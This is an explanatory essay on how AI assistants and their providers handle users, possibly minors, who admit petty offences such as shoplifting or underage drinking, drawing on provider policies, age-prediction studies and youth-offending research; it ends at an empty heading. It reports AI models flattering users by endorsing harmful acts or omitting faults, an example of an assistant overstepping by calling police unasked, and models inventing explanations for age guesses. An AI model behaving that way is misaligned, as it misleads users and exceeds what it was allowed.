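# How AI assistants should respond when a user, possibly under 18, admits to a minor offence

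## What happens when a user mentions a petty offence

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for homework, recipes and office work, but they also talk to them about their own lives. Some mention that they have broken the law, usually in a small way, such as stealing a cosmetic or drinking beer at fifteen. A low-harm breach like this is a petty offence, and a user's statement in a conversation that they have committed an offence is an admission. The assistant often cannot tell whether the user is an adult or a child. The provider is the company that runs the assistant, stores the conversations and can act on them. Much of the disagreement about what should happen after an admission is about what the provider should do, not how the assistant should reply.

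Three invented messages cover most of the ground:

- A: "I took a lipstick from a shop last week and feel sick about it."
- B: "I had four beers at a party, how do I get rid of this headache before mum sees me?"
- C: "We lift stuff every weekend, how do we get past the tags?"

None of the writers gives an age. The word "mum" in B suggests someone young who lives at home, probably in Britain, Ireland or Australia, but many 22-year-olds also don't want their mother to see them hung over. B may not describe an offence at all. Drinking four beers at a party is legal for a 19-year-old in Manchester but probably illegal in Ohio, where the drinking age is 21.

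### Sorting one admission from another

The writer of A has already stolen the lipstick and can now return it, pay for it, tell someone or do nothing. In C, the goods may be just as cheap, but the writer is still stealing and wants help with the next theft. B falls between the two. The writer has finished drinking but still has a headache, and the only remaining plan is to hide the evening from a parent, which is not a crime.

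OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published instructions for how its models should behave, distinguishes between mentioning an offence and asking for help with one. In the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should answer a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as the shopkeeper. If a user signals illicit intent, the model should withhold even facts it would have given in another setting. It should not refuse merely because a user mentions an offence. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, which is a geometry question until the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives for it.

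C is close to one of OpenAI's oldest test cases, from *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), in which a user wants tips for getting away with shoplifting and the ideal reply is only "I can't help with that." The later version also lets the model add neutral information about consequences or gently suggest alternatives, as long as it does not shame the user for asking. Under both versions, the model should refuse the second half of C. A contains nothing to refuse, and the only question in B is about a headache.

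Seriousness is a separate matter from timing. Someone can admit to a stabbing ten years ago, or announce that they mean to pocket a lipstick tomorrow. It is easy to run the two together, because anything planned sounds like a threat, and C then looks more alarming than it is. (C does strain the word "petty", though. Several people stealing every weekend for a year may take enough that neither the shop nor a prosecutor would call it trifling.)

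The writer of C also says "we", which implicates friends who have typed nothing and may never have used the service. Anyone who passes the message on exposes those friends too. Conversely, a user who writes that a friend took a lipstick may be worried about the friend, or may be describing their own theft to see how a confession would be received.

A user who admits to an offence may not be describing something they did. The message could be the first line of a short story, a dare, a hypothetical, or a test of what the assistant will do. It could also be about an older sister. OpenAI tells its model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That is a sensible rule for replies, since a kind answer does no harm if the offence never happened. But a call to the police could harm the user, and the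 assistant should give this uncertainty more weight as the consequences for the user grow.

The offence may also be the least important thing in the message. A 13-year-old whom an older group sends into shops every weekend could write C word for word. The writer of B may have left out other things that happened at the party. "Feel sick about it" in A is most likely ordinary guilt, but it might be a sign of something worse. An assistant will miss these cases if it attends only to the lawbreaking or politely ignores it.

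### Where the message goes

ChatGPT is the natural service to follow a message through. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, and 40 percent named ChatGPT as the AI they use most, well ahead of any other. Message C is the natural one to follow because it is the most likely of the three to trigger further action.

The model's reply comes first. The model receives the user's text along with the provider's instructions. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a set of principles for ages 13 to 17, which OpenAI includes in the instructions for accounts it treats as belonging to teenagers. The model then writes an answer that gives no help with the tags and perhaps says what happens to people who get caught or asks how the weekends started. It should not contact the police. In one example in OpenAI's Model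 Spec, a user is frightened by a stranger hanging around outside the house at night. OpenAI marks a reply in which the assistant announces that it is contacting the police as a violation, with the comment "Overstepping". If the model should not call the police unasked for a frightened user, it is hard to see how it could justify calling them about one who steals mascara. In any case, a chat reply is only text unless the provider has connected the model to tools such as email.

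The model controls that reply but not what happens afterwards. OpenAI assigns monitoring, blocking and action against accounts to the surrounding system, partly because the model will often lack the context to judge. An assistant should therefore not tell the writer of A that the lipstick will stay between the two of them, or warn the writer of C that it will have to report this, because other software and other people make those decisions.

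The provider's computers then store the message and the reply, along with the account they came from, for a period that varies with the company and the user's settings. A copy usually stays in the user's chat history, where anyone who picks up the device can read it. In Common Sense Media's census, 44 percent of the children said they use AI on a school computer or tablet, and 26 percent on a shared family device. The mother in B may therefore find out without any notice from the provider. Most of the children had some idea that their messages are kept, since 71 percent correctly answered that chatbots might use what people tell them for training.

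Automated checks also run on the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the use of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files against the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. OpenAI includes "illicit activity" among the uses its policies may prohibit, so C could well trigger a classifier. A and B contain much less for a classifier to detect, because neither writer wants help with an offence.

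If the system flags the conversation, trained staff read it. OpenAI's reviewers look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a signal without correctly identifying what the user meant. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of policy, or escalate it for closer investigation. For a bannable breach, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement involves only the company and the user. Even if the conversation needed no action, a stranger has still read the user's admission.

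Only a small number of conversations go further, and the possible recipients differ a good deal from one another.

Parents can receive alerts about a teenager's conversations only if they have linked their account to the teenager's. OpenAI limits these alerts to rare cases in which its system and its reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and it does not share the conversation itself. In August 2026 it added alerts about eating disorders (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The alerts do not cover shoplifting or beer, so a parent will almost certainly not learn about a stolen lipstick this way. Even the dangers they do cover may not trigger one. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new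 parent-linked accounts and triggered no alerts. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI describes no comparable notice to schools. A school is more likely to come across the message through a computer it owns.

A provider makes a referral when it sends the police information about a user without a request from them. OpenAI's test for a referral is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because a person who is planning violence may never spell out a target, a weapon and a time. That flexibility is for recognising violence and doesn't extend the test to stealing cosmetics. The risk in C is credible enough, and imminent enough with the weekend coming, but the harm is to a shop's stock.

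Courts are the exception because someone outside the company decides whether user data must be disclosed. A handover occurs when a provider complies with legal process requiring it to give user data to an authority or a litigant. The provider's own view of whether the offence was petty may then matter little.

### What the assistant and the provider can do

Five responses are available, and two of them belong to the assistant:

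- Let it pass: the assistant deals with whatever the user asked and leaves the offence alone.
- Counsel: the assistant takes up the offence in its reply, with advice, information about consequences or a suggestion to talk to someone.
- Record: the provider keeps the admission, either in the ordinary log or as a mark against the account.
- Alert: the provider notifies a parent or school.
- Refer: the provider informs the police on its own initiative.

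A single message usually draws several of these responses. When an assistant tactfully says nothing about the beer, the provider of any service that stores conversations has still recorded the remark, but the user sees only that the assistant let it pass. With C, the assistant may refuse and counsel in one reply while a reviewer decides separately whether to close the account.

Some responses undermine each other. If the assistant persuades the writer of B to tell her mother in the morning, but the provider alerts the mother that same night, the alert makes the assistant's good advice worthless. Some responses are also harder to undo than others. An assistant that was too stern about a lipstick can soften its tone in the next message, but a provider that has given a user's name to the police can't take it back.

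Recording matters more than its place in the middle of the list suggests, because the provider needs some record of the conversation before it can send an alert or referral about it. The list leaves out handover because the provider does not choose whether it happens, though it does choose how much there is to hand over.

### How many young people confide in assistants

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the largest of the recent surveys. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. They found that 82 percent had used AI to look something up, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion.

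"Advice" is a broad term, and the figures fall as the question gets closer to message A. In Common Sense Media's census, 86 percent of the children used AI in some form, and 67 percent had used chatbots, including 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12. Among the AI users, 57 percent had asked about their health or body, and 37 percent, or roughly a third of all children aged 9 to 17, had discussed feelings or personal problems. The share who had discussed feelings or problems rose with age, from 29 percent of users under 13 to 48 percent at 16 and 17. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* reports a much lower figure. In autumn 2025, 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, but only 12 percent had gone to them for emotional support or advice. Growth over the half-year between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but wording probably explains more, since a teenager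 can discuss a personal problem without thinking of it as emotional support.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. Most of these users said they had told no one about it.

Daily use also varies by country. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that 46 percent of adolescents in Brazil, 36 percent in the United States and 20 percent in France use chatbots daily. Gallup found that only 20 percent of a somewhat older group in the United States, Canada and Britain did so, so any of these figures could easily be off by five points or more.

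Only 5 percent of children in Common Sense Media's census said they would talk to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems, compared with 56 percent who chose a trusted adult and 32 percent who chose a friend. Among children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16 percent chose a chatbot. If admissions of petty offences follow the same pattern, which seems likely but is a guess, a disproportionate number will come from children who are already unhappy.

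None of these figures measures how often users admit to an offence, but even rare admissions could add up to a large number. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. If one in ten thousand of them mentioned a petty offence each week (a rate made up for illustration), there would be more than 100,000 weekly admissions on ChatGPT alone.

Many admissions of petty offences would come from adults. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share of young American adults who confide in chatbots is about the same as RAND found among people aged 12 to 21. A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 39 percent of American adults who use AI companions had shared things they would not tell other people. An admission could therefore come from someone of 13 or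 33. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages, but when the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers used accounts registered to adults and told ChatGPT they were 13, it acknowledged the age and the accounts stayed in the adult version.

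## Not knowing how old the user is

Most services start by asking new users to enter a date of birth or tick a box confirming that they are at least 18, but a 14-year-old who wants the adult version can easily lie. Users may also state their age in conversation or hint at it, for example by mentioning a maths exam. The provider can estimate age from account and usage signals, a method called age prediction. It can also ask for a photo of the user's face or an identity document. These checks are harder to fool than a date-of-birth box, but they require users to hand over much more personal information.

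These methods don't all inform the same decision. The model works from the conversation, while age prediction uses the account as a whole, so the two can reach different results for the same user.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. If it does, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens but stays open, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

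An adult placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. It sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images.

When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 version. OpenAI justifies this by saying it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and concedes that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy. The rule is probably less strict than it sounds, because every new account has almost no history, and if incomplete information were enough, every new adult would start in the under-18 version. A stated adult age evidently matters a good deal, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's adult-registered test accounts were never switched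 to that version. OpenAI's descriptions do not specify how confident the system must be to override a stated age.

They do not give an error rate either, describing the prediction only as "not perfect". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times mistook roughly 12 percent of under-18 users for adults. With about 100 million under-18 users a week, that would put some 12 million children in the adult version. The 12 percent figure dates from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The Decoder gives no matching figure for adults placed in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to "more than a few" adult subscribers, which is too vague to show how common the mistake is.

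### Guessing from the conversation

An assistant that receives message B in a new chat has one sentence to go on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well a system could identify minors from a longer conversation. They built 8,328 artificial Chinese dialogues and tested their system on 1,665 of them, in which no speaker stated an age or a stage of life. Half of the speakers were under 18. The adults were designed to be easily mistaken for minors, and included university students and people revising for professional exams. The system had to quote the words that supported its guess and check that each clue was about the speaker, because a parent asking about a child's homework also mentions school. It identified 90 percent of the under-18 speakers, and 94 percent of the speakers it flagged were under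 18.

That 94 percent depends on half the speakers being under 18. On ChatGPT, with about 100 million under-18 users out of roughly a billion, the share is nearer one in ten. If the error rates stayed the same, then among 1,000 users the system would correctly flag 90 of the 100 children and wrongly flag about 56 of the 900 adults, so more than a third of the flagged users would be adults. The error rates would probably also be higher in real conversations. These figures support Zhang and colleagues' warning against letting such a guess trigger high-stakes automated action by itself.

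Human review would be of limited help. Zhang and colleagues also asked 50 adults to read 40 of the dialogues, most of them picked for difficulty. The readers were right 73 percent of the time overall and 55 percent on the borderline cases, which is not much better than chance.

Writing style can mislead an assistant about a user's age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 8 percent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50 percent and DeepSeek V4 in 90 percent. The models did much worse when they had to estimate an age without a list of options. Even the best model gave an acceptable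 estimate for the teenager (a range that included 17 or a figure within three years of it) in only a third of trials.

Lee picked these three texts because they don't fit the stereotype, so the percentages don't measure how often models misjudge teenagers in general. They are still a reason for caution about message A, whose tidy sentence could easily come from a conscientious 15-year-old.

Younger children often talk to an assistant instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to three models, which placed the speaker over 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 percent of responses. In one case, connecting software had garbled the recordings without any warning. The model then placed children aged 5 to 10 in their thirties and forties and gave invented explanations for these estimates.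 A provider that tested only the model would have missed the fault.

### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic has no teen version of Claude.ai and requires every user to affirm at sign-up that they are at least 18. If a user says in conversation that they are younger, classifiers flag the account for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to children. It has said it is also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is underage. According to SQ Magazine (2026), Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it since July 2026 to ask some users to verify their age or identity, which can involve government ID or images of the face.

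Anthropic's guidance to the model is gentler than its rule for accounts. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from the model, recognises that Claude may still talk to children, for instance through other companies' apps. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to adapt to explicit or implicit signs that it is talking to a child and lean towards age-appropriate answers, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive information. Under the standing instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude should keep the conversation friendly and age-appropriate if it suspects that the user is under 18, and otherwise assume that the user is a capable adult.

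So when a user's age is in doubt, OpenAI's default is to treat them as a child, and Anthropic's is to treat them as an adult. The word "mum" in B is a fair test of this difference because it hints that the writer is a teenager but doesn't settle the matter. On a reasonable reading of the constitution, Claude could answer the headache question in a way that would also suit a 15-year-old, but should not tell the writer that they are too young to drink.

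In practice Claude has been less consistent than that. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds used Claude in January and February 2026. It often asked their age before discussing sensitive subjects, and when they dodged the question it assumed they were teenagers. But similar prompts only sometimes led to an age check, and Claude lost whatever it had worked out when a tester started a new chat. In one conversation, after a tester had described distress and escalating drinking, Claude refused a question about alcohol and addressed the drinking itself, but in a new chat it answered in detail.

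Common Sense Media also objected that Claude kept talking to users who had given strong evidence that they were teenagers, and argued that it should have refused or ended the chat. That would enforce Anthropic's terms, but it would be a harsh reply to an admission. A 15-year-old who confesses to stealing a lipstick and then truthfully gives their age could lose the account, but would keep it by claiming to be 19. The adults-only rule therefore gives teenagers a reason to lie about their age, even when the truth would improve the answer. The penalty for honesty is milder on ChatGPT, where a teenager who gives their real age at sign-up gets a restricted version.

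### When age decides whether there was an offence

An assistant that misjudges a user's age can also misjudge whether the user broke the law. In Germany a 17-year-old can legally buy and drink beer, because the minimum age for beer and wine is 16. In England a 17-year-old can't legally buy beer, but drinking it at a private party isn't an offence. In the United States the same teenager would usually be breaking the law, and so would a 20-year-old.

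Some acts are offences only because the person is young. American lawyers call these status offences, and the usual examples are drinking, truancy, running away from home and breaking a youth curfew. Countries also differ on who commits the offence. When a pupil in England skips school, the law allows prosecution of the parents but not the pupil, so a child who tells an assistant about it may be incriminating their parents.

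Shoplifting is unlawful for everyone, but a child below the age of criminal responsibility cannot be guilty of a crime. That age is 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany, so an 11-year-old who wrote message A could be prosecuted in England but not in Scotland. Social services or a family court may still step in when a child is too young to prosecute, and older children usually go through a separate youth system. An assistant that warns the writer of A about a criminal record needs to know the writer's age and country, but it may not know either.

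### What each mistake costs

An adult mistaken for a child may get a condescending reply, restrictions and a request for a selfie or passport. Some people object most to the selfie. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who would sooner cancel their subscription and delete their account than take one. A chatbot user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, left a platform after it imposed a restricted mode and asked for a face check, because they feared being hacked or identified. Someone who has just confessed to a theft has more reason than most to avoid linking their face to their account.

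If the provider mistakes a child for an adult, the child misses the protections of the teen version and gets answers meant for someone with an adult's body, legal position and freedom to act.

For message A, neither mistake does much damage. A 34-year-old may find a suggestion to tell a parent silly. A 12-year-old who gets the adult answer may read about job applications and criminal records, which could be frightening and wrong. The second mistake is somewhat worse, and much worse if "feel sick about it" means more than guilt.

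In B, mistaking a child for an adult matters most. Hangover advice often includes painkillers, and British health guidance is that children under 16 should not take aspirin unless a doctor prescribes it, because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Four beers also affect a slight 13-year-old much more than a grown man. Helping a 22-year-old hide the drinking from their mother is harmless, but helping a 13-year-old do so keeps the problem from the person best placed to deal with it. An adult mistaken for a child loses very little here, as long as the assistant still answers the question about the headache.

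The assistant should give the writer of C the same refusal whatever their age. Age matters more for what the assistant asks next, because a child may be stealing under pressure from older people.

OpenAI's cautious default is therefore reasonable for choosing how to reply. It becomes harder to defend as the consequences for an adult mistaken for a minor grow from a slightly careful answer to a restricted account or a demand for ID.

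### One reply for a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old

An assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by writing replies that suit readers of any age. This works surprisingly well for petty offences. The refusal in C doesn't depend on the user's age. In A, the assistant can acknowledge the guilt, talk about returning or paying for the lipstick, and suggest confiding in someone the user trusts. In B, it can recommend water, food and sleep, and warn that repeated vomiting, confusion or slow breathing after drinking calls for emergency help. If a fact does depend on age, the assistant can say so in one short sentence without asking, such as "don't take aspirin if you're under 16".

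OpenAI takes the opposite view, that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult. Some experimental evidence supports this, though it mostly concerns younger children. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, put 500 questions that a child might ask to 13 models. They asked each question with no sign of the user's age, then with wording that suggested a child, and then with an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. Compared with the version with no cues, wording that suggested a child raised the average score by 0.89 points, and stating the age raised it by 1.67.

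Part of that gap arises because the scoring rewarded simple, concrete language for 7- to 11-year-olds, so a good answer for an adult would lose marks. Nobody scored the child-friendly replies for their usefulness to an adult. The specific failures are more informative. Arif and colleagues found insufficient safeguarding in 80 percent of the replies written without any age cue. Of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, a quarter recommended going to a parent or family member without qualification. "Tell your parents" is therefore poor general advice even for children, and "tell an adult you trust" is safer.

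Other facts about a user may be more useful than their age. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that builds a profile of an adolescent user, assesses risk in the context of the conversation and rewrites the user's prompt before the model answers. The layer cut the rate of harmful replies from 17.1 to 5.3 percent. This result fits the idea that a teenager's circumstances matter as well as their age, though it does not isolate the effect of age.

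A single reply for all ages fails when the right action, and not only the wording, depends on age. A 30-year-old can take the lipstick back alone, while a 12-year-old should probably bring an adult. A 7-year-old may not follow a reply full of conditions. B's case is the hardest, because no one answer to "before mum sees me" suits both a 22-year-old and a 13-year-old, and it would be absurd to suggest a mint if the user is 22 and a confession if the user is 13. The assistant can leave that part of the message unanswered, guess the user's age, or ask for it, though an honest 13-year-old on Claude.ai who is asked risks losing the account.

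## Letting the remark pass

An assistant that lets an admission pass answers the question and does not comment on the offence. In reply to message B, it helps with the headache without mentioning the beer.

Refusing to answer is different from letting the remark pass, because the user gets no answer and usually leaves thinking they wrote something unacceptable. Approval is different too, because even a friendly remark like "Everyone does that at your age" is a comment on the offence. "No judgement here!" probably also counts as comment, since it brings up judgement, even if only to rule it out.

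### The argument for saying nothing

The case for this response has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user did not ask for a moral opinion.
2. Uninvited moral comment is disrespectful and makes people less candid.
3. Most petty offending in adolescence stops without intervention.
4. Therefore the assistant should answer the question and move on.

The first premise is true of B, whose writer wants to get rid of a headache. It is doubtful for A, because a writer who says they feel sick about a theft has already raised the moral question, even if they haven't asked it directly.

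The second premise contains two claims. The claim about respect is based on autonomy, the idea that people are entitled to run their own lives and judge their own conduct. A user who mentions dodging a train fare while asking for a recipe knows that fare-dodging is wrong, and an assistant that points this out treats them as if they had never thought about it. The assistant also doesn't know the user and lost nothing through the offence, so it has less standing to complain than a friend or the railway.

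Autonomy is a good reason not to nag, but it doesn't rule out one sentence about the offence. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of leaving people to their own choices, objected to compelling people for their own good but accepted reasoning or even pleading with them. He also limited the principle to adults and to conduct that harms nobody else. The writer of B may be 13, and the lipstick belonged to a shop.

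Experiments on confidentiality have found that teenagers hold back when they expect an adult to pass on what they say. A disapproving sentence is a much smaller threat than a call to a parent, so its effect on candour is less certain. Still, a teenager who gets a lecture about four beers may well not mention the beers next time, and the assistant would then be advising on a headache without knowing its cause.

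### Do young people stop by themselves?

The third premise is the easiest to test. The best American figures on drinking come from Monitoring the Future, a long-running University of Michigan survey of school pupils. *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens*, from NIDA, the US government's drug research institute, reports that in the 2025 survey, 11 percent of eighth graders (aged about 13 or 14), 24 percent of tenth graders and 41 percent of twelfth graders had drunk alcohol in the past year.

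Those figures rise with age, whereas they would fall if young people were stopping. Underage drinking does end without intervention, but only because the drinker turns 21 and drinking becomes legal. The premise is therefore true of the offence, but it is no reason to worry less about the drinking.

Drinking is also much less common among the youngest pupils than it used to be. According to Axios' *Today's teens are a more sober, less social generation* (2026), 46 percent of eighth graders, 65 percent of tenth graders and 75 percent of twelfth graders in 1997 had drunk alcohol in the past year. When a 13-year-old has four beers at a party now, most of their classmates have not drunk at all that year.

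Shoplifting fits the premise better. In *Patterns and causes of juvenile offending*, Markina (2026) analysed a 2023 survey of Estonian pupils in grades 8 to 11. About 6 percent of those aged 14 to 16 had shoplifted in the past year, compared with 4 percent of 17-year-olds and 2 percent of adult pupils in upper secondary school. Part of that fall reflects who was still at school, because upper secondary pupils generally have better marks and discipline. The survey also compared different pupils at one time, rather than following the same pupils as they grew up.

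Far more teenagers have stolen something at some point in their lives than in a given year. *The role of contextual factors, school-related attitudes and behavioural traits*, a survey of adolescents, found that 34.6 percent had ever stolen. We would expect this gap if most young people who steal do it only for a short time, though the survey question covered any theft, including from a brother at home.

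Criminologists call the wider pattern the age-crime curve. Offending rises steeply through the early teens, peaks at about 17 and then drops. In *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior*, Moffitt (1993) reported that the number of active offenders falls by more than half by the early twenties and that almost 85 percent of former delinquents have stopped by 28. The peak arises mainly because more people offend at that age, rather than because the same people offend more often.

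Moffitt explained the curve by dividing young offenders into a small group who behave antisocially from early childhood and carry on as adults, and a much larger group who start in adolescence and stop as adult life begins. Members of the larger group are physically mature but have little of the money, freedom or status of adults. Stealing and drinking look grown-up to them, so they copy peers who already do both, then lose interest when adult life offers better rewards. Among the boys in a New Zealand cohort of 1,037 children born in 1972 and 1973, 5 percent were persistently antisocial from the age of 3, and about a third started between 11 and 15.

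Later estimates are similar. *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure* puts the persistent group at under 10 percent of the population and the adolescence-limited group at over 25 percent, which implies that at least 70 percent of antisocial teenagers are in the group expected to stop. *Research Review*, an assessment of Moffitt's theory, adds a third group, who had severe problems in early childhood but gave up antisocial behaviour by adolescence. In the New Zealand cohort, this group was about as large as the persistent one.

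An assistant can't tell which group a user belongs to from one sentence about a lipstick. By 15, the late starters in New Zealand were breaking as many kinds of law as the early starters, and just as often. Moffitt also cites an American attempt to identify future career offenders at their first arrest. Even with information about the offence, the offender's age, sex, race and class, their friends and their attitudes, the predictions were no better than chance.

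Some late starters also fare badly in later life. Popli, Maughan and Rowe (2025), in *Mid-life outcomes of young people's antisocial behavior*, followed roughly 6,000 people born in Britain in 1970. Parents had answered questions about stealing, lying, bullying, disobedience and destroying belongings when the children were 5, 10 and 16. Those who scored in the top tenth only at 16 had worse outcomes in middle age than people who had never scored that high, including more arrests and more smoking, even after adjustment for family background and school ability. Popli and colleagues conclude that antisocial behaviour in young people "is not transient". But one stolen lipstick, which a parent may never hear about, would not put a 16-year-old in the top tenth. The finding is more worrying for the writer of C, who steals every weekend.

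The curve has flattened since Moffitt wrote. *The International Youth Crime Drop* (Oberwittler and Svensson, 2025) found that police-recorded youth crime fell by 50 to 75 percent in many countries, and that self-reported offending in the United States and Sweden fell by 35 to 40 percent between the 1990s and 2015. Self-reported property crime has since risen again in five European countries. Moffitt called it "statistically aberrant" for a teenager to refrain from crime, but in Markina's survey four in five pupils had committed none of the listed offences in the past year. The contrast is somewhat smaller than it seems, because a yearly figure leaves out earlier offences that a lifetime figure would count. Young people who still offend may be less typical of their age group than young offenders used to be, although the evidence is mixed.

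So most young people who shoplift will probably stop. But the premise is that they stop *without intervention*, which the age-crime curve can't establish. Those who stopped include some who were caught by the police and many more who were spoken to about it by a parent, teacher or friend. Moffitt expected the late starters to respond to rewards and punishments, so other people's reactions may be part of the reason they stop. Whether arrest and prosecution help is a separate question. Although the curve is a good reason for an assistant not to be alarmed by a petty offence, it only weakly supports saying nothing about it.

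### Silence as approval

A user may take silence to mean that the assistant sees nothing wrong. The closest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three collections of text. The first held 3,027 requests for personal advice that humans had also answered. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the poster in every case. The third held 6,560 statements about harmful acts, some of them illegal, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The researchers used another model to classify the replies. Among replies that took a clear side, they counted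 how many endorsed what the user had done or planned.

On the advice requests, the models endorsed the user's action 48 percent more often than humans did. They sided with the poster in 51 percent of the forum cases and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts.

Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then measured the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

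People who got the approving version were less willing to make amends, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined disputes and 10 percent in the live chats. They were also more certain they had been right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approval.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, and no group received a reply that left the subject alone. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gap came from approval making people less willing to make amends and how much from criticism making them more willing. The participants were adults, with an average age of about 38, in disputes with people they knew. A teenager who has wronged a chain of chemists may feel differently.

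Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues classify replies that answer the user's question without addressing the action as implicit endorsement. This is almost exactly what letting a remark pass means. Human checkers could not reliably tell these replies from neutral ones, so the main results leave out both categories. Whether letting a remark pass looks like approval seems to depend on the reader and the case.

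Newer models also leave faults unmentioned. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having each one judge forum posts independently and also reply to the posters directly. Models that had found the poster at fault often left that verdict out of the reply. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the rates vary with the model, the language and the topic. Developers can also train against the problem. The method in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) is meant to produce a model that never endorses a harmful action, but a model can withhold endorsement without reprimanding the user.

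Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether silence did any good. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated the approving replies as better and were more inclined to return. A provider that adjusts its assistant to please people could easily end up with one that says "don't worry about it" instead of tactfully staying silent.

### What else an admission may contain

Some admissions are also about hunger, pressure, addiction or distress. In Markina's survey, shoplifting was significantly more common among young people whose families were short of money, so a user who mentions taking sandwiches may not have enough to eat. Pressure from others is also possible, since Moffitt describes persistent offenders using other teenagers as lookouts, as drug customers and to get rid of stolen goods.

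Addiction is harder to spot from a single message. *Clinical implications of a history of stealing on psychiatric disorders* reports strong links in adults between stealing and impulse-control, substance-related and addictive disorders. Kleptomania, a disorder of compulsive stealing, affects only about 0.3 to 0.6 percent of people and begins at an average age of almost 19, so it is unlikely to explain the theft of one lipstick.

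Most petty offences have no such cause, and an assistant that treated every mention of beer as a sign of trouble would be as tiresome as one that moralised. But the argument for silence applies only to moral comment. If the message gives a reason to ask, the assistant can still ask "Have you got enough to eat at home?" or "Is someone pushing you into this?" without saying whether stealing is wrong.

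### When to let it pass

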